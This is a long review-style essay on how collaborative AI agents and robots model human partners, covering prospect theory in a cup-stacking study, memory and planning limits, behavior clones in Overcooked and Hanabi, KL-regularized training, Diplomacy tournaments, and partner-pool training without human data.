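In the second task, a person and a robot arm stacked five cups into a tower together. A stable tower never fell and earned 20 points. An unstable tower took less work and earned 105 points if it stood, but it collapsed 80% of the time and earned nothing. The unstable tower was worth 0.2 × 105 = 21 points on average, so a robot that models people as noisily rational predicts that they will build it.

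In an online study, 50 people watched five videos of each tower and said which they would build. All five stable towers stood, and one of the five unstable ones did. People strongly preferred the stable tower. The log KL divergence was −8.7 for the prospect-theory model and −1.3 for the noisily rational model. The Stanford AI Lab's account of the work reports that 84% chose the stable tower in preliminary studies. With that share, a model that always predicts 50% would score about −1.4, so the noisily rational model did no better than a coin toss, as the proof implies.

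Ten people from Stanford then built towers with the actual robot. After ten practice trials, each person built one tower with a robot that modeled them as noisily rational and one with a robot that modeled them using prospect theory. They chose the stable tower in 75% of the trials. The noisily rational robot started by reaching for the cup that the unstable tower needed, so it often got in the person's way and had to plan again. With the prospect-theory robot, people finished faster (t(9) = 2.89, p < .05), and the arm traveled a shorter distance (t(9) = 2.24, p < .05). They also felt the work went more efficiently. Their preference for the prospect-theory robot fell just short of significance, and their ratings of how well each robot understood them did not differ significantly.

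This study matters more than the fit to the survey because it measured whether better predictions improved the work. But it had only ten participants, six of whom had worked with the robot before. It also doesn't show that prospect theory was necessary. A robot that counted which tower people had built in practice would also have learned to predict the stable one, and Kwon and colleagues did not test such a robot. Prospect theory would be more useful if parameters fitted in one task also predicted choices in another.

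To test this, the researchers had 17 people play two maze games in which there was a 95% chance that one set of rewards applied and a 5% chance that another did. They fitted each person's parameters on one game and predicted their moves in the other. The prospect-theory model predicted the moves better (p < .05). Twelve of the 17 took a risk for a 5% chance of 25 points instead of a certain 2, but 15 gave up a higher average reward to avoid a 5% chance of losing 10. Both choices fit the fourfold pattern. Players had only two minutes per game, so some may not have had time to work out the best route.

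### Naming the bias is not enough

A robot that used the parameters Tversky and Kahneman published would make the wrong prediction for the towers. With α = 0.88, the certain 20 points are worth 20^0.88 ≈ 14.0, and 105 points are worth about 60.1. With γ = 0.61, the 20% chance gets a weight of 0.261, so the unstable tower is worth 0.261 × 60.1 ≈ 15.7. The theory therefore predicts, like the noisily rational model, that most people will build the unstable tower.

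The prediction depends on two distortions with opposite effects. Because each extra point counts for less than the one before, 105 points seem less than 5.25 times as good as 20, which favors the stable tower. People also overweight small probabilities, so a 20% chance seems larger than it is, which favors the unstable tower. The table shows how the balance changes with the parameters. Values can be compared only within a row.

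| Assumptions | Stable tower | Unstable tower | Predicted favorite |
|---|---|---|---|
| True points and probabilities | 20 | 21 | Unstable |
| α = 0.88, γ = 0.61 | 14.0 | 15.7 | Unstable |
| α = 0.70, γ = 0.61 | 8.1 | 6.8 | Stable |
| α = 0.88, γ = 1 (true probabilities) | 14.0 | 12.0 | Stable |

With γ at 0.61, the predicted favorite switches from one tower to the other when α falls below about 0.81. With α = 0.7 and θ = 1, the choice rule predicts that people will choose the stable tower 80% of the time, which is close to what they did. The noisily rational model with θ = 1 predicts 27%.

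The result also depends on the reference point. Kwon and colleagues count every score above zero as a gain. But someone might regard the 20 points as already theirs, since the stable tower guarantees them. Failing with the unstable tower would then feel like losing 20 points, and succeeding like gaining 85. With the same median parameters, including λ = 2.25, the gamble is now worth about −8, well below the stable tower's value of 0. Tversky and Kahneman point out that no formal theory predicts how people will frame a choice, so a robot's designer has to guess the reference point or estimate it from data.

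Engineers therefore have to fit the parameters to people, and a single choice isn't enough. The last two rows of the table both predict the stable tower, but they differ on other choices. Offered 80 points for certain or a 90% chance of 100, a person described by the third row takes the 80 points, while one described by the fourth takes the gamble. Kwon and colleagues warn that with too little data, a robot could overfit the extra parameters.

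### Odds learned from experience

Tversky and Kahneman's students read the odds on a screen, whereas the people who worked with the robot learned them by building towers. Psychologists have found that this difference can change what people choose. *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* gives an example much like the towers. Most people who read about a choice between a 10% chance of £10 and a certain £1 take the gamble, but most who learn the odds by drawing outcomes one at a time take the certain £1.

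*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. In the experiments, people sampled outcomes from two options before making one choice that counted. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) reports an average difference between described and experienced odds of 18.7 percentage points when one option was safe and the other risky, as with the towers, and 7 points when both were risky.

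Most of the difference comes from small samples. Someone who tries the unstable tower five times has a 33% chance (0.8^5) of seeing it fall every time, and could then reasonably conclude that it never stands. But Wulff and colleagues found that a gap remained even when the outcomes people saw matched the true odds. The outcomes also matched the odds in the online tower study, where exactly one of the five unstable towers stood.

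It is less clear whether people who learn from experience give rare outcomes too little weight. Wulff and colleagues count 12 analyses that found underweighting and 14 that found overweighting, and they attribute the disagreement partly to differences in method. Later papers don't settle the question. *Effects of Initial Experiences on Risky Choice* (2026) repeats the usual view that people underweight rare events they learn about from experience. *Decomposing Intolerance of Uncertainty* (2025) fitted prospect theory to choices involving side effects and found that weights were still distorted after experience, but less so. It estimated γ at 0.43 for described odds and 0.71 for experienced odds, where 1 means no distortion.

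For the towers, a small change in weight would be enough to make the model predict that people choose the stable one. With α = 0.88, it predicts this whenever the 20% chance gets a weight below about 23%, and the published parameters give that chance a weight of 26%. People may have avoided the unstable tower because they had learned its odds by watching it fall, without being more cautious than Tversky and Kahneman's students. The mazes fit this explanation, since players there knew the odds in advance and the published parameters correctly predict that most would prefer a 5% chance of 25 points to a certain 2 points (a value of 2.2 against 1.8).

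A robot that uses prospect theory needs to account for how its partner learned the odds, which can change while they work together. A new worker who has read that a gripper drops 5% of its loads may stand well back from it. After a month without seeing it drop anything, the same worker may stand too close.

### Small losses for the person, large ones for the robot

The average values of the two towers differ by only one point, so a person who builds the stable tower gives up very little and has little reason to think harder about the choice. But if the robot expected the other tower, it reaches for the wrong cup and has to start again, which takes the same time whether the person gave up one point or ten.

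At a junction, a driver who finds braking and accelerating about equally attractive loses little by doing either, but the choice matters much more to a car turning left across that driver's path. Braking leaves the road clear, while accelerating causes a collision. Kwon and colleagues conclude that people are most likely to choose the worse option when the expected rewards are close. People also have the least reason to correct themselves in these cases.

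The tower example shows roughly how close the values of two options must be for the models to predict different favorites. With α = 0.7 and γ = 0.61, a person prefers a certain 20 points to a 20% chance of any prize below about 136 points. A 20% chance of 136 points is worth about 27 points on average, so the two models predict different favorites only when the gamble is worth between 20 and 27 points. With a prize of 200 points, both predict that most people will gamble. A designer can check whether the choices in a task fall in such a range, and whether a different prediction would change what the robot should do. If either answer is no, the noisily rational model is good enough.

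A robot can also protect itself without predicting people's behavior any better, for instance by waiting whenever it is unsure. Kwon and colleagues distinguish their method from this kind of caution. A car that always waits is safe but slow, and it could go if it correctly predicted that the other driver would stop.

### Repeated errors and similar options

Prospect theory changes how a model represents the value people place on options, but the model still treats their remaining errors as independent of one another. Laidlaw and Dragan give the example of a commuter with three routes to work. Route B is the shortest, but the commuter takes route A four days in a row. Most observers would expect route A on the fifth day, but a noisily rational model with a known reward still predicts route B because past choices don't affect its prediction.

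Laidlaw and Dragan assume that people choose among whole policies instead of choosing each action separately. In their model, the probability that a person follows policy π is proportional to exp(β·J(π)), where J(π) is the policy's expected return and β plays the same role as θ. Policies with higher expected return start out more likely, and each action the person takes raises the probability of the policies that fit it.

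A simplified version of the commuter example shows how quickly this works. Suppose the model starts with a 90% probability that the person habitually takes route B and a 10% probability that the habit is route A, and that people depart from their habit 5% of the time. One trip by route A raises the probability of an A habit to 68%, and a second raises it to 98%. These updates require no information about why the person prefers route A.

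A real task has too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network that takes a random vector as an extra input. Each vector produces a different but consistent player. The training rewarded high scores and variety. They generated thousands of games with these players and trained a second network to predict the next action from the earlier ones. This required no human data because they knew the reward in Overcooked.

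Laidlaw and Dragan tested the predictions on Carroll and colleagues' recordings of people playing in three of the kitchens. The noisily rational model did no better than random guessing. The new model predicted people nearly as well as a behavior clone. The clone had learned from recordings of other games, while the new model relied only on what had happened so far in the current game, which lasted under three minutes. In all three kitchens, an agent trained with the new model also scored higher with a human proxy than one trained with the noisily rational model. Giving the agent a memory of its partner's earlier actions hardly changed its score, which is surprising if people are predictable because they are consistent. Laidlaw and Dragan suspect that agents with memory were harder to train. They did not test the agents with people. The model also assumes that people are close to optimal,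 so it may predict badly when someone is not.

The result is a concern for systems that try to infer what people want, because a model that can't explain someone's behavior when given the goal is unlikely to recover the goal from the behavior.

Bobu and colleagues found a different fault in the noisily rational model, one that exists even if people make no systematic mistakes. Suppose two equally good routes lead around an obstacle, one on the left and one on the right. The model predicts that half of people will go left. Adding two more routes on the right, almost identical to the existing one, lowers the prediction to a quarter, even though people still face much the same choice between left and right. Robots often face this problem because there are countless slightly different ways to move an arm or cross a room.

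The correction divides the weight of each route by the number of similar routes. An online study tested it with 77 people. In the group with one good route on each side, 47.5% went left. In the group with three similar routes on the right, 41% went left, where the noisily rational model had predicted 23% and the corrected model 47.5%. The result differed significantly from the noisily rational model's prediction but not from the corrected model's. Only 37 people saw the three similar routes, so the study can't rule out a small effect from similar routes.

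### Limited planning and fading memory

Some models attribute people's errors to limits on what they can compute or remember, such as how far ahead they plan. Suppose one path earns 1 point immediately, and another earns 3 points but only after three steps. A person who looks only two steps ahead takes the first path every time. They would switch if the larger reward came one step sooner, but an observer could mistake their choice for a persistent error or a preference for the smaller reward. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) modeled people in this general way, as planners with a limited budget for inference.

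*More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) studies people whose memories fade. In its example, someone looking for a misplaced phone may search several unlikely places, but the search makes sense given what they remember. The researchers call such a person belief-biased, because their choices are good ones for someone with mistaken beliefs.

They tested the idea in a simulated T-shaped maze. The simulated person has to look at an object in a room at the bottom, walk up a corridor and turn toward the matching object at the top. At every step, each memory of the object may disappear, with a fixed probability called the forgetting rate. The researchers trained a separate policy for each of 11 forgetting rates, and the policies differed in sensible ways:

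| Forgetting rate | What the simulated person does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Looks once and goes straight to the matching object |
| 0.4 | Looks several times before leaving |
| 0.7 | Forgets on the way and goes back to check |
| 1 | Skips the room and guesses |

Looking several times helps because each look adds a copy of the memory, and only one copy has to last. With a forgetting rate of 0.4, a single memory has a 22% chance of lasting three steps, while the chance that at least one of three memories lasts is 52%. The extra looks and the return trip count as errors under a noisily rational model, but under the memory model they are the best the person can do.

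A program can also infer a person's forgetting rate from their behavior. Zhu and colleagues' program starts with many guesses about the rate. For each guess, it simulates what the person might remember and works out what someone with those memories would do. It then gives more weight to the guesses that best predict each new action. Its average error fell by 90% within 45 steps.

The researchers then trained an assistant that watches the person without knowing their forgetting rate. At each step it can do nothing, remind the person of the object for a small penalty, or say which way to go for a larger one. It learned to leave people with good memories alone and to remind moderately forgetful ones, often just before the turn. When the forgetting rate was 0.9 or more, it gave directions, since the person would probably forget a reminder immediately. A model that treated all mistakes as random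 error would give the assistant no basis for choosing between a reminder and an instruction.

The experiments favored the method, however, because all the people were simulated and the same memory model produced and interpreted their behavior. The program started with an exact model of forgetting and had to estimate only one number. Real people forget in more complicated ways and may write things down. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their memory model is probably too simple for realistic behavior.

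### Are there too many biases to list?

One objection to building in biases is that the list never ends. Tversky and Kahneman start from five ways in which choices under risk violate the standard theory. A household robot would also have to allow for impatience, habit, forgetting and much else, and these can interact. As Ho and Griffiths noted, it is hard to know which bias will dominate in a new situation, and that is when a robot most needs a reliable model.

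The main reply is resource rationality, which Zhu and colleagues call computational rationality. On this view, people make good use of limited time, memory and computing power, and many biases are side effects of those limits. A designer would then model a few limits and work out which biases follow from them.

The research on learned odds shows how this could work. Suppose a person samples each option ten times and picks the one with the higher average. This rule contains no bias about probabilities, and sampling more may not be worth the effort. But an outcome with a 5% probability has a 60% chance of never appearing in ten draws. Many people will therefore choose as if it didn't exist, and an observer who knows the true odds will say that they underweight rare events. Unlike a list of biases, the model would also predict that the apparent bias shrinks when sampling takes little effort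 or when much is at stake.

Limits on memory and planning can produce other errors in the same way, but nobody has shown that they produce all of them. People choose differently when they read the odds than when they learn them from experience, and this gap shrinks but doesn't disappear when the samples they see are representative. None of the models described here derives loss aversion from a limit on computing, or explains why people choose differently when the same options are worded differently. The agent's model of people still needs separate parameters for these effects.

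Resource rationality also has drawbacks. To predict someone with a given limit, a program has to solve the task as that person would, then repeat this for every other limit the person might have. One small maze and one kind of forgetting required 11 separately trained policies. Different limits can also lead to the same behavior. When the true forgetting rate was 0.4, the program for a time assigned 0.6 a substantial probability. If researchers can choose the limit after seeing a mistake, they can explain almost any mistake as a sensible response to some limit. To test the theory, they have to estimate a person's limits in one task and use them to predict what the same person does in another, as Kwon and colleagues did for attitudes to risk with their 17 maze players.

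## Learning a model of people from their recorded behaviour

A designer who cannot list people's biases in advance can record what people do and train a program to predict it. The recordings contain regularities that no psychologist has named. For example, *Optimal Behavior Prior* (Yang, Carroll and Dragan, 2022) reports that people playing Overcooked spend more than half of all timesteps waiting because the game runs so fast. No theory of risky choice predicts this, but a program trained on recordings of the game learns it easily.

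### Ten thousand gambles

The best evidence for learning comes from choices between gambles, where learned models can be compared directly with prospect theory. Ho and Griffiths describe how the results changed as the data grew. In a 2015 competition, entrants received people's choices for 90 pairs of gambles and had to predict choices for new pairs. Models written by psychologists and economists tended to beat standard machine learning, and the winning model combined rules of thumb that psychologists had already described. In a later competition with 210 pairs, fairly generic machine learning beat the psychological theories.

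Joshua Peterson and colleagues (2021) then analyzed choices for more than 10,000 pairs of gambles, which was enough data to test whole families of theories. Under expected utility theory, the chance that someone picks a gamble is proportional to exp(Σ p·u(x)), where p is the probability of outcome x and u(x) is its value to the person. The researchers used a neural network to find the function u that best fitted the choices, instead of assuming a formula for it. For prospect theory, they did the same with the function that distorts the probabilities. They also trained networks without these constraints, including one that took both gambles as input, so that the appeal of one could depend on the other.

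When trained on all the data, an unconstrained network predicted people's behaviour better than any existing theory. But a mixture of the classic theories matched its accuracy with much less data. This suggests that the network mostly learned when each known theory applies, and learned few entirely new biases.

A learned model can also help researchers find patterns they had missed. Ho and Griffiths describe a method in which researchers use a network's predictions to find flaws in a simpler, readable model, then improve that model until it predicts about as well as the network. Agrawal and colleagues applied this method to more than 10 million judgments about which pedestrians a self-driving car should hit when a collision is unavoidable.

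A gamble involves only one choice, but a robot has to predict long sequences of actions, each of which changes the situation for the next. It will also rarely have thousands of recorded situations to learn from.

### What happens when a clone leaves the recordings

A clone learns only from the situations in the recordings. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, point out that its errors compound as a result. One odd move leads to a situation slightly unlike the recordings, where the next move is more likely to be odd too.

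Even a low error rate matters in a long task. Suppose a clone has a 1% chance at each timestep of making a move that no person would make, and never recovers once it does. The chance that it is still playing like a person at the end of a 400-step round of Overcooked is 0.99^400, or about 2%.

More data helps, but even clones trained on many games can fail often. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) trained clones on 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games of Hanabi, in which people averaged about 23 points out of 25. A team that makes three bad plays scores zero. The two-player clones predicted about two-thirds of people's moves in new games, yet scored zero in 11% to 18% of games with copies of themselves. The three-player clones, which had less data, scored zero in 66% to 76%. The clones had still learned something about how people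 play. One three-player clone averaged 7 points with copies of itself but 19 with two stronger, human-like agents, which presumably kept the game in situations like those in its training data.

Yang and colleagues found a worse case in Overcooked. They trained a clone on 20 games, each in a different kitchen, and gave it the full state of the game instead of the hand-picked features that Carroll and colleagues had used. The clone delivered no soups in any of the five test kitchens. Yet it scored about as well on the usual measure of prediction error as models that could cook, mostly because it gave too much probability to waiting. A program that always waited would be right more than half the time but would never make soup, so prediction error alone is a poor guide to whether a model will be useful as a training partner.

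### Learning to exploit the clone

Carroll and colleagues' 2019 remedy was to train an agent as a best response to a clone. Reinforcement learning steers the agent towards whatever earns the most reward with that partner, including exploiting the partner's quirks. Suppose a Hanabi clone plays its newest card whenever its partner gives a certain odd sequence of hints that never occurs in the recordings. The agent may learn to rely on this response, even though the same hints would baffle a person.

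In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) warn that if an agent trained to play with a clone of human players overfits to the clone's flaws, people who play with the agent may abandon their usual way of playing, or quit because their partner seems to make no sense. In their experiments, a clone trained on about 235,000 Hanabi games scored 19.7 with a copy of itself, while an agent trained to play with the clone scored 23.2 with it. Because another agent scored about the same with much stronger partners, they suspected that the first agent had overfitted to the clone's flaws.

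If the clone is bad enough, using it can be worse than having no human model. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, agents trained with the clone that could not deliver soup did worse with a simulated person than agents trained by self-play. The 2019 result therefore depended on a reasonably competent clone, which the hand-picked features made possible.

### More clones

One response is to train the agent with several clones, so that it can't rely on the quirks of any one. Knott and colleagues tried this in four new Overcooked kitchens, with about 30 recorded games in each. They trained 20 clones on the same recordings, starting each from different random settings. The clones probably differ most in situations the recordings cover least, which is where a single clone would be easiest to exploit.

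The researchers tested the robustness of the resulting agents with unit tests, an idea borrowed from software engineering. Each test puts the agent in a situation where the right action is obvious and checks whether the agent takes it. In one, the partner holds a finished soup and insists on delivering it, so the agent has to get out of the way. In another, the partner has stopped playing, and the agent should notice and take over. Other tests leave useless objects on the counters or put the wrong object in the agent's hands.

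Training with 20 clones instead of the single best clone improved both the test scores and the average reward with a separate set of artificial partners. But no agent trained by reinforcement learning passed more than 65% of the tests. The researchers' hand-written planner passed 86% of the tests about unusual situations and 95% of those about unusual partners, or 75% when recognizing the partner required memory.

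Agents trained with such planners generally did worse than agents trained with clones, although the planners behave sensibly even in situations that nobody has recorded. The researchers had given the planners human-like limits, such as pausing to think, planning only a few tasks ahead and sometimes moving at random. Using a varied group of planners usually made no difference or did harm. The researchers call this result surprising, but suspect that the group was too varied for the agent to learn to deal with all of it.

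Starting practice rounds from situations in the human recordings raised most of the test scores, while the average reward stayed the same or fell. A designer who looked only at average reward would therefore have missed some of the gains. Neither measure involved real people. The researchers had first tried testing with people, but behaviour varied so much that they would have needed a huge number of participants.

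### Starting from good play

When recordings are scarce, a clone needs much of the data just to learn the basics of the task. Yang and colleagues avoid this by assuming that people's behaviour is closer to expert play than to random play. They first train a network by self-play on randomly generated kitchens until it is nearly optimal, then continue training it on the human recordings. Because the network learns to cook during self-play, it only has to learn from the recordings how people fall short of optimal play.

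This amounts to choosing a different prior, the statistical term for a model's assumptions before training. Starting a network from random values effectively builds in the assumption that people act at random, while starting it from good play builds in the assumption that they are nearly optimal. Training then revises that second assumption as far as the recordings require.

Trained on the same 20 games, the new clones delivered soups, and their scores were much closer to those of the simulated person they imitated. Agents trained with these clones scored best with that simulated person in almost all the test kitchens, though sometimes by a small margin. These agents also kept out of the simulated person's way, while self-play agents often forced it to change course.

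The simulated person in this experiment was a program with parameters partly fitted to human data, and its main weakness was slowness. Starting the model from good play should work well for people who choose the right plan but carry it out slowly, though it may work less well for those who tend to choose the wrong plan. In situations that the recordings don't cover, the model will tend to assume expert behavior, the same assumption that made self-play agents fail.

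### Staying close to human play

Another remedy lets the agent improve on the clone but charges it for moving away. If τ is the clone's policy, the agent looks for the policy π that maximizes

U(π) = R(π) − λ·D(π ‖ τ),

where R(π) is the expected reward and D is the KL divergence between the two policies,

D(π ‖ τ) = Σ π(a)·log(π(a)/τ(a)).

The divergence grows fastest when the agent often takes actions that the clone almost never takes. For a single decision, the best policy is

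π(a) ∝ τ(a)·exp(Q(a)/λ),

where Q(a) is the reward the agent can expect from action a. If the clone gave every action the same probability, this would be the noisily rational formula with θ = 1/λ. The recordings add information about which actions people actually consider.

An invented example shows what λ does. The clone makes an ordinary move 90% of the time and a better move, worth 1 point more, nearly 10% of the time. A third move is worth 1.2 points more than the ordinary one, but only because it exploits a flaw in the clone, and the clone makes that move once in 100,000 turns.

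| λ | Ordinary move | Better move | Exploiting move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89% | 11% | 0.001% |
| 1 | 77% | 23% | 0.003% |
| 0.1 | 0.04% | 99.9% | 0.07% |
| 0.01 | under 0.001% | 0.002% | 99.998% |

When λ is large, the agent copies people, including their mistakes. When λ is very small, the agent pursues reward and takes the exploiting move. At values in between, it chooses the best of the actions people take.

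Dizdarević and colleagues measured this in Hanabi. They started several agents from the same clone and trained them by self-play with different penalties. Their version of the formula weights the reward by 1 − λ, so λ runs from 0 to 1. They counted perfect and zero scores in 5,000 games between copies of each agent, and checked how often the agent's preferred move matched a person's.

| λ | Perfect games | Zero-score games | Human moves predicted |
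|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 143 | 0 | 33% |
| 0.01 | 247 | 0 | 43% |
| 0.13 | 1,599 | 0 | 61% |
| 0.20 | 1,821 | 0 | 63% |
| 0.70 | 1,166 | 113 | 67% |

The clone also predicted 67% of moves. With the penalty at λ = 0.20, the agent lost only a few points of accuracy and no longer made game-ending errors. With no penalty, the agent kept little of the human play it had started from and did badly when paired with the original clone. Starting from human play is therefore not enough in Hanabi without the penalty.

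### Diplomacy and Hanabi with real people

Researchers at Meta developed the penalty for games including Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory but can hardly win without helping one another. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk and have to signal through their moves. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) added the penalty to a program that looks ahead before each move, to keep its play close to human play. At λ = 0.001, the program scored about 5% higher than without the penalty and predicted human moves about 6% better.

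Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, went further by using a range of λ values. Their agent, Diplodocus, assumes that the other players vary from near-copies of the clone to players who pursue reward more freely, and it plays with a low λ itself. It therefore expects people to make human mistakes, though fewer than the clone makes, and looks for a strong reply.

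They tested two versions in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people. Each game had one program and six people, who knew that a program was playing but not which player it was. The seven players in a game split the total score, so the average is one-seventh, or about 14%.

| Program | Use of human data | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Penalty for leaving human play | 27% ± 4 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Same, with some weaker penalties in training | 26% ± 4 |
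| Best response to a clone | Trains with the clone | 23% ± 4 |
| DORA | None | 13% ± 3 |

DORA's training method had produced superhuman play in a two-player, zero-sum version of Diplomacy, but in games with six people DORA did slightly worse than average. This strongly supports using human data in games that mix cooperation with competition. The evidence for the penalty is weaker, because in games with people the gap between Diplodocus and the best response to a clone is within the margin of error. The gap was much larger in games against other programs, where Diplodocus scored 28% or 29% and the best response scored 18% (each ± 1).

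Hu, Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern in Hanabi. They used the penalty with several values of λ to generate games by players of different strengths, which took 500 graphics processors 42 hours. They trained a network on these games to serve as the human model. They then trained an agent, again with a penalty, to play with this model, and had the agent look ahead during play to avoid serious mistakes.

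Fifty-six people, from beginners to experts, each played one game with this agent, one with an ordinary best response to a clone and one with a human expert they didn't know. The average scores were 17.2, 16.7 and 14.5, with standard errors of 1.3 to 1.5, so the two agents were about equal and their lead over the human experts is uncertain. Participants who were experts themselves scored highest with the human experts (23.1, against 19.3 and 16.9 with the two agents), probably because both players shared conventions.

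In a second test, experts played up to 20 games each, alternating between the agents. The penalized agent averaged 22.2 points and the ordinary one 21.2 (p = 0.097). Of the penalized agent's games, 32% were perfect, compared with 23% of the ordinary agent's (p = 0.058). These results favor the penalty but are not conclusive. Researchers have since used similar penalties in driving simulations.

### A contest with little human data

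A robot maker entering a new market will not have a quarter of a million recorded interactions. Dizdarević and colleagues set up a challenge to test which methods work with less data. They released 3,079 Hanabi games, 1,858 of them with two players, and kept the rest of their 147,621 games private. They used the full collection to build four human proxies, which are clones improved by self-play with a penalty. Entrants can't download the proxies, and each agent gets one official run of 1,000 games per setting on the organizers' server.

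These proxies are better than the ones in the 2019 Overcooked study. They use the whole history of the game, so they can respond to an unfamiliar partner. They also give hints about as often as people do. But the organizers have not yet tested them with people, and all the recordings come from one online community that follows a written set of conventions.

The initial results were as follows, with scores out of 25:

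| Method | Human data | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | None | 21.0 | Not tested |
| Best response to a clone | Released games | 19.4 | 11.9 |
| Partner-pool training | None | 14.0 | 11.6 |
| Other-play | None | 13.9 | 12.9 |
| Clone improved with a penalty | Released games | 12.8 | 14.0 |
| Self-play | None | 10.2 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, given the conventions | Written rules | 9.9 | 14.6 |
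| DeepSeek-R1 | None | 5.4 | 14.4 |
| Clone alone | Released games | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| Best response to a clone (for comparison) | Full collection | 22.6 | 18.8 |

With two players, a method that used no human data beat every method that used the released games. This result depends on the amount of data, since a best response to a clone trained on the full collection scored even higher (last row). That agent had an advantage, however, because its clone and the proxies were trained on the same recordings. The small dataset also helped less than it could have because the methods used it poorly. Dizdarević and colleagues conclude that the field needs better ways to learn from a few thousand games.

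DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, had no special training for Hanabi. It played only 100 games per setting, so its lead with three players is uncertain. Later models have been tested playing with copies of themselves. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) compared their scores with 80,699 games that people had logged, and found the best models about level with the lower quartile of human players. Like other self-play scores, these are weak evidence of how well the models would play with people.

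### Language models as models of people

One way to predict what a person will do is to ask a language model, since these models are trained on a great deal of text about how people behave, including the psychology of bias. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested this on choices between gambles. Models such as GPT-4o predicted that people would choose the option with the higher average value more often than people really do. People make a similar mistake when they interpret one another's choices, and the models' interpretations closely matched theirs. Language models may therefore have learned what people believe about human behavior better than they have learned how people behave.

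The models in that study are now old, but more capable ones may have the same problem. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, gave models questionnaires, reasoning problems and economic games designed for people. The models were highly rational overall, especially the larger ones. Groups of models were also more cooperative and more uniform than groups of people. The study tested the models' own choices, not their predictions of human choices, but it suggests that a language model may be a poor substitute for a person.

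The obvious correction is to train the model further on human choices. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues trained an open language model, Llama 3.1, on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, with more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. The resulting model, Centaur, predicted the choices of new participants better than existing psychological models did. It also worked on some experiments whose story or structure had been changed.

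Critics, including the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers, objected that good predictions don't make Centaur a theory of the mind. They reported that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits in a memory test, where people manage about seven.

One reply is that a robot needs predictions, however they are produced. Ho and Griffiths made a similar point in 2021, writing that the mechanisms behind people's decisions might matter less to an engineer than the decisions themselves. This answers the objection about theory but not the one about digits, where the prediction itself is wrong. An assistant that relied on Centaur to predict how well people remember digits would not repeat a phone number for someone who needed to hear it again. As with the Hanabi clones, good average performance on recorded tasks is little evidence of how the model will perform when someone changes the task.

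Zhang, Liang and colleagues use a language model differently in *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (June 2026). They had GPT-4o write two sets of if-then rules for Overcooked. The first set predicts what the partner will do next. For example, if the partner has just picked up an onion, it predicts that they will put it in a pot. The second set uses that prediction to choose the agent's action. GPT-4o then revised the rules over ten rounds, using reports of how the rules had worked with an artificial partner. The finished rules are an ordinary program that people can read and that runs without further calls to the language model.

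The researchers recruited 20 volunteers, nearly all new to the game, and compared three versions of the agent. The first had no prediction rules. In the second, GPT-4o wrote prediction rules as a step toward choosing the action rules, but the agent didn't use the predictions during play. The full version did use them, and it had the highest average score with people in all five kitchens. The version with no prediction rules had the lowest in each. Most of the comparisons were statistically significant, though the sample was small.

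If a soup is ready and the person is likely to deliver it, the agent can fetch onions for the next one. Using the predictions helped less reliably with artificial partners. The version that didn't use them during play scored higher in three of the five kitchens, perhaps because those partners' actions were harder to predict. The rules came from GPT-4o's general knowledge and from practice with programs, not from recordings of the volunteers. They predict the next sensible step in making soup and contain no model of bias. This was apparently enough to help in a game where people mostly know what to do but do it slowly.

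## Doing without human data: varied partners and varied environments

Recordings of people are slow and expensive to collect, and an agent trained on them can fail in situations they don't cover, so some researchers use none. They treat a person as one more unfamiliar partner, and expect an agent that has practiced with enough different partners to cope with people too. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, a team at DeepMind argues that the main difficulty is producing a varied set of training partners, and that doing without human data also avoids privacy concerns. Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, add that recording becomes more expensive when a second person joins the team, because the data must also cover how the people coordinate with each other.

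Carroll and colleagues found that training an agent with a clone of human players helped, but one objection was that the clone helped only because it behaved erratically. Methods that do without human data build on this objection. If it is right, an agent needs variety more than human data, and programs can supply the variety.

### Fictitious co-play

The DeepMind team's method, fictitious co-play, is a form of partner-pool training with two stages. In the first stage, the researchers train 32 agents separately by self-play. The agents differ only in the random starting values of their networks, but this is enough for them to settle on different conventions. The researchers keep three versions of each agent: the untrained agent, a partly trained one that earns about half the final reward, and the finished one. These form a pool of 96 partners that vary in both habits and skill. The unfinished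 versions need no extra training, since every agent passes through these stages anyway.

In the second stage, the researchers freeze the 96 partners and train a new agent with them, picking a partner at random for each round. Unlike the partners in population play, a frozen partner never changes, so the new agent has to do all the adapting. The new agent's network has a memory of the round so far, which lets it adjust to its current partner.

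Strouse and colleagues trained other agents with different pools of partners to find out which kind of variety mattered. The table gives the average number of soups delivered in a 540-timestep round across the five kitchens.

| Pool of partners | With the human proxy | With new self-play agents of mixed skill | With untrained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 agents, three copies of each | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
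| 32 finished agents only | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| 32 finished agents with four network designs | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |
| Three copies of each and four network designs | 9.9 | 11.1 | 8.4 |

Leaving out the unfinished copies cut the score with the human proxy by more than half. The score with untrained partners dropped even more, which is less surprising because the full pool contained partners just like them. The number of agents mattered less. An agent trained with a pool of only four agents, with three copies of each, delivered 8.4 soups with the proxy, far more than the agent trained with 32 finished partners. Enlarging the pool beyond 32 agents hardly helped.

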